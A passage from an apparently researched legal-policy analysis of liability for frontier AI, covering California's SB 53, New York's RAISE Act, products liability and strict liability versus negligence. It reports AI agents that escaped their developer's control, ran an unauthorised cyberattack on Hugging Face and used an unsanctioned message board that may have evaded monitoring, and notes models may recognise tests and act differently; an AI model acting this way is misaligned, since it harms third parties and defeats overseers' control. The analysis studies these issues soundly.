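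OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but nobody was killed or injured, and nobody stole the weights. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evade their developer's control, both of which are on the list of catastrophic conduct. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and the damage came nowhere near either. This would weaken any argument by the attorney general that a catastrophic risk materialises as soon as such conduct does any harm.

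Deception is the only category that requires no injury or loss. It has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception looks narrower than that, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not trying to make them deceive it. The attorney general could have argued that the agents' unauthorised message board was a way of evading monitoring. OpenAI would have answered that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, and that agents hunting for information about a test do not demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. The state considered the attack to be below the threshold.

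An earlier draft might have covered the incident. The committee's list of concessions also includes limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE both counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, uses California's four categories instead, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference.

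The rest of SB 53 could still apply. If OpenAI broke any promises in its published framework about isolating or monitoring models during tests, the attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that anyone was hurt. OpenAI also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But SB 53 gives neither the office nor the attorney general power to stop a dangerous experiment, so Bonta had to rely on older laws to ask for an injunction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had criticised the lack of such a power eight months before the attack.

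A more broadly worded reporting duty does not guarantee that developers will report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. But OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

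### Whether the duty returns through the courts

SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a developer that complies with it can still lose a negligence case. The developer's published disclosures may help the plaintiff win.

Deception claims are the most obvious. A developer could once avoid them by making no promises, but now it has to publish something on all ten topics, and the state can compare every specific promise with what the company did. California's Unfair Competition Law is also stricter than SB 53 because it has no exception for good faith. Breaking a framework would probably also count as an unlawful practice under that law, which would let the attorney general seek an injunction, a remedy SB 53 does not provide. These claims hold a company to the care it has promised, but they don't help if the company honestly describes a bad plan.

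Published frameworks also make it easier to prove industry custom. They all cover the same topics, so a plaintiff's lawyer can compare them. If four of five developers promise to cut off any agent that starts probing industrial equipment, the fifth will be in much the same position as the tugs without working radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. If all five drop the promise, the lawyer loses that evidence.

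Negligence per se could bring the duty back most directly, because it lets a court treat the breach of a statute as a breach of the duty of care. In California it takes the form of a presumption, under section 669 of the Evidence Code. The plaintiff must show that:

- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused the death, injury or property damage;
- the statute's purpose was to prevent that kind of event;
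- the plaintiff was among the people it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Suppose the stranger orders an agent to attack the utility and then leaves it to work alone, and the blackout kills 60 people. The developer had promised in its framework to monitor for such attacks but never turned the monitor on. The victims' families would argue that the developer violated its statutory duty to comply with the framework, that the monitor would have stopped the agent, and that this was the kind of disaster the legislature had in mind. A missed reporting deadline would help them much less, because they would have to prove that someone would have acted on a timely report and prevented the blackout.

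The developer can argue persuasively that negligence per se borrows the legislature's judgment about what care requires, and in SB 53 the legislature left that judgment to each company. A court that borrowed the companies' own rules would hold developers with better plans to a higher standard than developers with worse ones. The families could reply that if the legislature cared only about transparency, it would have had little reason to make companies comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. SB 53 does not address the point. A judge might well let the jury treat the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of negligence but refuse to apply the presumption.

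New York's highest court explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) that violating a statute that imposes a specific duty can be negligence per se, while violating an agency's regulation is only some evidence of negligence. The legal effect of a violation could therefore depend on whether the requirement came from the RAISE Act or from the new office. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

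Negligence per se would not help victims in any of these states if the developer had followed a weak plan. They would have to persuade a jury that the plan itself was careless, as they would without these laws.

### The case for disclosure first

Defenders of the disclosure laws think it is too early to do much more. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written now may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way of collecting the evidence that later rules will need. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

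A jury cannot compare a developer with its peers without knowing what those peers do, and a specialist who insists on six weeks of testing needs data to justify it. Published frameworks and test results would make a future duty of care easier to apply and fairer to developers.

But the argument supports adding disclosure more than it supports removing the duty. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would both have required published plans, and neither prescribed particular tests. Defenders of dropping the duty need to show that keeping it would make disclosure less informative, perhaps because companies would write vaguer plans if a court could judge whether they were good enough. That is plausible, since lawyers review what companies publish. But SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it penalises developers for breaking specific promises.

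A disclosure-first approach also works only if developers disclose what legislators most need to know. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a danger before it has killed anyone, but SB 53's reporting requirements leave out most near misses. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had had any.

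The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. On the state's reading of the law, the first report does not have to include the Hugging Face attack.

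## Products liability and product-safety regulation

If a developer follows a weak safety plan and its model injures someone, the victim still has to persuade a jury that the developer was careless. Products liability might reduce what the victim has to prove. It makes a company that sells a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, and most of the trial concerns the product's condition. California adopted the modern rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which held that a man injured by his home power tool did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

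Lawyers call this strict liability, but the name fits some kinds of defect much better than others.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from the maker's own design, like one bicycle in ten thousand with a cracked weld. The maker is liable for it even if its inspections were excellent. A *design defect* affects every unit, as when a bicycle model's brakes fail in the rain. A product has a *warning defect* if the maker gives inadequate instructions about a danger that it knew of or should have foreseen.

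Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so one copy rarely has a manufacturing defect that the others lack, as a product with a cracked weld might. A plaintiff could argue that the rules a developer publishes for its model are the intended design, and that a model that breaks them is defective even if every copy does so. If courts accepted this, developers would be liable for many failures no matter how careful they had been, and they would have a reason to publish vaguer rules.

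### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. For example, jurors know without expert testimony that a steering wheel should stay attached to the car.

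The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In many states the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have made at an acceptable cost. Under the California jury instruction, reproduced in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what other disadvantages it would have had. Most of these factors are also in the Hand formula for negligence. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a vehicle's design was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

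The main difference in California is who bears the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In the earlier example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 15,000, and the $20 million safeguards are worth buying only on the first figure. If the jury finds the experts equally convincing, the victim loses in negligence, but the developer loses under California's design test because it has not proved the lower figure. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the wording of the test when nobody can measure the risk.

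### A model that helps build a weapon

Suppose a man gets a general-purpose model to help him make poison gas and kills twelve train passengers with it. Their families sue the developer.

The families would probably lose under the consumer-expectations test, because the model's customer was the poisoner and the model gave him what he wanted. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a fertiliser manufacturer over the material in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), partly because they could not show that the fertiliser "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". Ramakrishnan considers such results perverse, since the people who need protection are the ones the bomb injured. The families could ask the court to use the passengers' expectations instead, but few passengers have any expectations about how a chatbot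 screens chemistry questions.

The risk-utility test suits the families better. Their lawyer would propose the same model with a filter that blocks requests about chemical weapons. If a rival already uses such a filter, the developer will struggle to argue that it is impractical. The developer could still argue that the filter would block legitimate questions from toxicologists and students, and the jury would have to weigh that loss against the danger. The families could make much the same argument in a negligence case.

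Product law helps plaintiffs less if no filter works, because in states that require a reasonable alternative design they have none to offer. Courts there may still find a product defective if it is very dangerous and has very little social value, but a model that also writes software and tutors children has substantial social value. A negligence claim could instead challenge the decision to release the model at all, as the attorney general could have done under SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

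Ramakrishnan objects more generally that many failures in AI development have little to do with design. Employees who review suspicious accounts might ignore an alert about the poisoner for three days, even if the model is as good as anyone knows how to make it. If a second model was supposed to raise the alert, the court might have to decide whether that model was part of the product the company sold. A court hearing a negligence claim could skip that question and ask whether the company had monitored its customers with reasonable care. Plaintiffs can often bring both claims, but he worries that jurors told to think about design will carry that focus over to the negligence claim.

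### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only if the model is a product. Products liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software might also be a product.

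The leading AI case began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024. He had formed an intense emotional bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service.

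In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. She said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect.

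The ruling has limited authority. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective. National Law Review notes that the court refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, and the parties later settled.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between the app and its ideas "completely nonsensical", because nobody can describe an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He thinks intangible things can never be products. He also warns that the component claim could make any company that supplies a model to other businesses strictly liable for whatever they build with it. That would greatly affect frontier developers, which sell much of their output to other businesses.

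Conway's distinction would be hard to apply in the poison-gas case. The developer would argue that instructions for making a gas are information, like the mushroom encyclopedia. The families could reasonably reply that the defect was the missing filter, but the filter matters only because of what the model would otherwise tell people. An agent that breaks into a utility by itself is a much easier case, because the software's actions cause the damage without anyone having to read or believe anything.

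Other courts have divided over whether apps and websites are products. A Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California accepted that some features of social media platforms could be products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. A finding of negligence does not depend on whether a platform is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

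California may soon have to answer the question for general-purpose models. In February, an order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought a group of lawsuits against OpenAI before one judge, although the proceeding's title does not decide the question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in one of these lawsuits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, rely on the consumer-expectations test. The test fits such a case fairly well, because most people have some idea of how a chatbot should treat a suicidal user.

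Another of the coordinated suits is closer to the grid case. First County Bank is suing on behalf of a woman whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. She was a bystander to his conversations with ChatGPT. The son's estate has sued separately in federal court, where a judge in April 2026 rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss the case because of the state lawsuit, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge did not decide the product question.

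The companies are contesting these theories. In a suit over a man's suicide, Google argues that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for products liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence would be harder to use in a newer suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband and get away with it (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

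### Uses and losses outside product law

Even if every court decided that models are products, product law would cover only models that a company had sold or otherwise distributed commercially. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so product law would probably give Hugging Face no claim, but negligence law might.

The same limit applies to theft. If an employee copies a developer's weights and sells them to a terrorist group, which uses the model to kill people, the developer has distributed nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law can deal with such a case. He cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. He also gives the example of a developer that lends an unreleased model to an outside tester without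 checking the tester's security.

It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights for free counts as commercial distribution, though it probably does if the company hopes to gain business from it. If courts dropped the commercial requirement to hold more developers liable, the change might also expose a hobbyist who puts a downloaded model in a free app, because products liability law holds everyone in the chain of distribution responsible for a defect.

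California has let bystanders sue under products liability law since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so the ventilator patient's family and the warehouse could both sue the grid developer. The restaurants could not, because products liability covers harm to people and property, and they lost only business. A negligence claim by the restaurants would probably fail too.

### The AI LEAD Act

Three recent texts try to settle some of these questions by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to sue the developer of nearly any AI system. A victim could win by proving any one of the following:

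- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

Liability under the last claim is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous", so a court might return to comparing risks and benefits to interpret the term. For the first claim, victims would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the product's design was manifestly unreasonable. That would be harder than meeting California's existing rule, though the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

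In the grid case, the stranger's crime would not by itself defeat the strict liability claim, because the bill covers systems misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the restaurants could sue if they showed that the defect was a proximate cause of their losses. State attorneys general could recover damages on behalf of individuals, a power that SB 1047's final text left in doubt. However, nobody could sue under the main provisions until the system had harmed someone.

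The bill is less clear about models that a company never sells. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds a system for their own commercial use, but its design standard applies at the time of "sale or distribution". A court would have to decide how that standard applies to a model used only inside the company.

PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* is a bill with a similar structure. Its synopsis lists legal claims over design, warnings and promises, but no separate strict liability claim.

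### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would classify frontier models as products whether companies sell them as software or as a service. It would also treat harmful outputs as part of the product, so developers could no longer rely on the mushroom-encyclopedia argument under state law, though they could still raise the First Amendment.

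The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do. The model must handle at least two domains of human thought and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if it ran without human control. The many Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could therefore qualify. The $2 million biology model would probably be excluded again, because the bill exempts models built and used only for a single task.

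Courts would apply the state's existing tests for defects and also consider how well people could control the model, how the company tested it, and whether its safety and security measures were reasonable. Many of these considerations resemble SB 1047's factors for reasonable care. Considering them would also address Ramakrishnan's objection that a focus on design leaves out testing and monitoring, but only by making much of the product test about the company's conduct.

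The bill is strict toward developers who release their models' weights. A developer could avoid liability by showing that someone else had substantially altered its model and that the alteration caused the harm. But this defense does not cover changes that the developer should have known the release would make possible. If someone cheaply removed the safeguards from a published model, as people have done many times, the original developer would probably remain liable.

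Developers would have to keep records of tests and incidents for six years. If records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This assumption would help a plaintiff suing over stolen weights, since the developer's information security is one of the listed considerations. However, the bill does not explicitly apply product law to a model the developer never distributed.

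### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left in dispute whether software counts as a product. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity.

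A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This avoids the fertiliser problem, because the court can consider what the public is entitled to expect, regardless of what the customer wanted. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. When technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both once the claimant shows that they are likely, and the company can then try to rebut the presumption. A developer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the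 time, unless the country has removed that defence.

However, it covers a narrow range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The warehouse company would get nothing for its stock.

| In the grid case | AI LEAD Act | Model bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's family | Can claim | Can claim | Can claim |
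| Warehouse's stock | Can claim | Can claim | Cannot claim |
| Restaurants' lost trade | Can claim, if the link is close enough | Usually cannot, under existing state law | Cannot claim |
| If the developer had only used the model internally | Unclear | Unclear | Only if it first used the model commercially in the EU |
| Public enforcement | State and federal attorneys general | None of its own | None of its own |

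In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A European warehouse owner would therefore have to rely on national negligence law without that help.

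### Approval before sale

Even the most generous of these laws would apply only after someone had suffered harm. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, and Ramakrishnan notes that regulators in other industries counteract this by requiring tests and disclosure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most demanding system. A company may not sell a new drug until it proves to the agency that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, normally through controlled trials on patients. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market without the agency having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

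Moving the burden of proof to developers would have serious consequences in 2026. If a regulator had required Anthropic to rule out misalignment in its July models, Anthropic might not have been able to release them. METR thought the risk was probably low but did not think Anthropic's report could establish that with confidence.

Approval also depends on being able to measure risk. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, a statistician can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Evaluators can't estimate a model's catastrophic risk this way, because they can't release it thousands of times and count how often a catastrophe follows. They can give a model thousands of dangerous requests and count how often it helps, but they then have to guess how many people will make such requests in earnest and how many will succeed. A general-purpose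 model also has no single stated use to test.

A Lawfare essay proposes combining FDA-style review of AI before release with products liability afterwards. Lawsuits could then deal with dangers that the review missed.

### Self-certification and recall

Carmakers in the United States certify that their new models meet federal safety standards. They do not need approval before selling a model, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards. The law requires the standards to be objective. For example, one standard limits the injury measurements from instruments in a crash-test dummy when the car hits a barrier at a given speed, so two laboratories should get roughly the same result.

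NHTSA can also order a recall over a safety defect that no standard covers, but if the manufacturer contests the order, the agency has to prove the defect in court. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that the agency could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without explaining their engineering cause. That rule would suit AI models, because developers often cannot explain why a model fails, but it would not help against a catastrophe that had never happened, because it depends on past failures.

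Product-safety regulation for frontier models would need the equivalent of a crash test. Existing evaluations are a start, but a model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests, as regulators exposed in 2015, but the company had programmed them to. Recall would work well for a model on the developer's own servers, which the company can withdraw in minutes, but it would barely work for a model whose weights the developer had published.

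### Hazard reporting

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of kinds of household goods, most of which it never sees before they go on sale. It relies heavily on companies' duty to report hazards. A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that is unsure whether it must report can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, and the company does not have to admit that the product is defective.

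The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, but if the company refuses, it has to prove that the hazard exists. The penalty for failing to report can reach $17.15 million for a related series of violations, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Reporting doesn't need as exact a standard as approval does, because a report only starts an investigation. Reporting would be the easiest of the three systems to adapt to AI, and SB 53 already contains a narrow version. A reporting duty modelled on the CPSC's would have to cover models that companies use internally, or it would miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

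### Where SB 1047 fits

SB 1047 most resembled the regulation of car safety, in which manufacturers certify their own compliance, but it had no equivalent of crash tests. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, signed statements of compliance and released their models without prior approval. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation. The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents resembled the duty to report product hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

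| | Who bears the burden of proof | When the state can act | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The company | Before any sale | Safety and benefit in a stated use |
| NHTSA | The agency, after the company certifies | Usually once cars are on sale | Performance in set tests, or a pattern of failures |
| CPSC | The agency, after the company reports | Once a hazard comes to light | Whether a hazard is substantial |
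| SB 1047 | The attorney general | From before training | Whether care and risk were reasonable |

The bill's duties began earlier than the others, but their standard was the least exact. Like OSHA's general duty clause, they applied to dangers that no detailed rule covered. The June draft's "reasonable assurance" standard would have moved the bill closer to the FDA's approach by requiring developers to justify their confidence, though not to obtain a licence.

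AI Frontiers questions whether courts and state officials have the expertise to set safety standards for AI. A specialist agency might learn faster because it would see every developer's tests, not only those disclosed in lawsuits. But it would face the same scientific uncertainty, and a mistaken rule would bind the whole industry at once.

### The federal review of 2026

In 2026 the federal government began something like an approval system without a statute creating one. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's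 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

Like drug approval, the review takes place before release, and a developer has strong reasons not to release a model over the government's objection. A draft Senate bill would give the government explicit power to block models. But a drug company knows what it has to prove and receives a decision it can challenge. The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the government's AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which dangers the government tests for, how much risk it accepts, or whether it treats competing companies alike.

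Thirty days may also be too short for the government to test a model before its release. If a competent test of whether the model can attack electricity utilities takes six weeks, the government could finish in time only if the developer had already done much of the work or agreed to delay the release.

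## Strict liability compared with negligence

A regulator reviewing a model before release must decide whether it is safe enough, and a jury in a negligence case must decide much the same thing after someone is hurt. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide this, because the developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. The debate over strict liability starts from an analysis by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

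### How much care, and how many models

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) distinguished two decisions that affect how much harm an activity causes: how carefully to do it and how much of it to do. A driver, for example, can reduce the risk of harm by slowing down near a school or by driving fewer miles.

In his model, *x* is the level of care, *y* is the amount of the activity, and *l(x)* is the expected harm to other people from each unit of activity at that level of care. The injurer gets a benefit *a(x, y)* after paying for the care. Society's net gain is then:

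*a(x, y) − y × l(x)*

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm, so its expected gain is the same as society's and the choices that are best for the injurer are also best for society.

Under negligence, a court sets a level of due care, and an injurer that meets it pays no damages. If the court sets the level accurately, meeting it costs less than paying for accidents, so the injurer takes due care under this rule too. But the injurer doesn't pay for the harm that remains, *y × l(x)*, so it engages in too much activity, continuing until another unit brings it no further benefit. In Shavell's example, a careful driver goes out on a whim because pedestrians bear the extra risk. With businesses, the effect works through prices. Taxi fares that leave out accident losses are too low, so people take too many taxis.

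Suppose a developer could release up to five models. As in the earlier example, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and $20 million of safeguards would halve that chance. The developer buys the safeguards under either rule, which leaves $25 million of expected harm per model.

| Model | Profit after paying for safeguards | Remaining expected harm | Released under negligence? | Released under strict liability? |
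|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $80 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $30 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | $10 million | $25 million | Yes | No |
| Fifth | −$5 million | $25 million | No | No |

Releasing the fourth model earns the developer $10 million and leaves society $15 million worse off. A court could discourage the release indirectly by requiring more care than is otherwise worthwhile. Requiring another $15 million of safeguards per model would make the fourth unprofitable, but would also burden the first three. The example assumes that the developer could pay $500 billion, which few companies could.

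Another advantage of strict liability is that it encourages precautions that courts cannot police (Shavell 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). A construction firm might replace an old crane if it had to pay for any accident. Under negligence, it might keep the crane, knowing that an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm should have replaced it.

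Strict liability has a matching weakness when victims can also reduce the risk. A utility that expected full compensation might connect more of its equipment to the internet than it should. Courts can reduce the award if the utility was careless, but not every decision to put too much equipment online counts as careless. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm alone gives both sides the right incentives, because they cannot both bear the whole loss.

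### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. Someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite can recover damages even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, compares frontier AI development with these activities.

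The usual tests come from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but do not have to. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) gives judges six factors to weigh. For training and deploying a frontier model, they point in different directions:

- *A high degree of risk.* Most conversations with a chatbot harm nobody, and no one can measure the chance of a catastrophe. A plaintiff would do best against a developer whose own tests showed that its model could attack infrastructure.
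- *The likelihood that any harm will be great.* This factor favours strict liability if the court looks at catastrophes, but less so if it looks at the smaller harms that are far more common.
- *Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk.* METR did not think Anthropic's report could rule out misalignment in its July models, which suggests that care may not be enough. But if a properly isolated sandbox would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, negligence law can deal with that kind of incident.
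- *Whether the activity is uncommon.* Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI.
- *Whether the place is unsuitable.* Location matters little for software that people can reach from anywhere. Running hacking tests on a machine with a route to the internet, however, is rather like storing gunpowder in a town.
- *Whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.* This is the developer's best factor, because the same model that could help an attacker also writes software and answers medical questions.

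Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, has only two requirements. The activity must pose a serious, foreseeable danger of physical injury or damage that remains "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage.

The words "all actors" would make it harder for victims to establish this kind of strict liability in the grid case. The attack would not have happened if the stranger had behaved reasonably, so the developer could argue that the danger came from misuse. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused, for the same reason, to apply this kind of liability to sellers of dangerous things, including guns. It would fit better if an agent attacked a utility when nobody had asked it to.

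The developer could also argue that AI is in common usage. An activity can count as common even if only one company engages in it, if it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipelines are. Victims would answer that the dangerous activity is training and releasing frontier models, which very few companies do. Ramakrishnan expects that answer to weaken as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities.

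Shavell would abolish the common-usage requirement, which limits strict liability to uncommon activities. Courts have used it to exempt dams, fireworks displays and the transport of hazardous substances, although a dangerous activity does more harm when more people engage in it. He found no other country with this limit, and traced it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. A state legislature could ignore the requirement and declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

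### Weil's case for strict liability

In his LawAI commentary on SB 1047, Weil starts from the standard economic argument that companies do too much of a risky activity when other people bear part of the harm. Strict liability corrects this without banning anything, because a developer can still release a model that it expects to be worth more than the harm it causes.

He then argues that negligence cannot make developers pay for some of the most worrying failures. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil writes that when models behave in ways current science cannot predict or prevent, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Under negligence, victims receive no compensation if the developer did everything a careful company could do.

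A court would have similar difficulty judging safety research that a developer never did. Suppose a $50 million research programme would have found a reliable way to stop strangers from getting past a model's safeguards. After the blackout, the ventilator patient's family would have to show that a reasonable developer would have funded the programme, that it would have succeeded, and that the result would have stopped this attack. The last two points would be very hard to prove because the research never took place. Under strict liability the family would not have to prove any of the three, and the developer would fund the programme if it expected to save more than $50 million in damages.

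This argument relies on developers knowing the risks of their models better than courts do. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) makes the related point that victims cannot see the design and safety choices they would have to criticise. A developer's estimate of the risk need only be better than the one a jury could form from the evidence at trial, which is likely because the developer has the test results and the staff who understand them. But even under strict liability, a developer that is too optimistic about its model will take too few precautions and release too much.

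*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, who thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still nascent. Unsettled norms are mainly a problem for negligence, which, unlike strict liability, requires a standard of care.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, objects that strict liability would make developers pay all the costs of their models although they receive only part of the benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a fully general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim even though the model had done nothing but teach programming.

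Most of the damage from such a rule would come from models that refuse to help. Suppose a model is asked about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to take an overdose, but earns almost nothing extra when the answer prevents one, it will make the model refuse too often. Similarly, suppose the fourth model in the table also brings $40 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. Releasing it would leave society $25 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would not release it.

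Shavell and Weil would solve this problem with subsidies for activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's answer about medicine, because the developer could take the money and still make the model refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which he thinks would take more expertise than it is likely to have.

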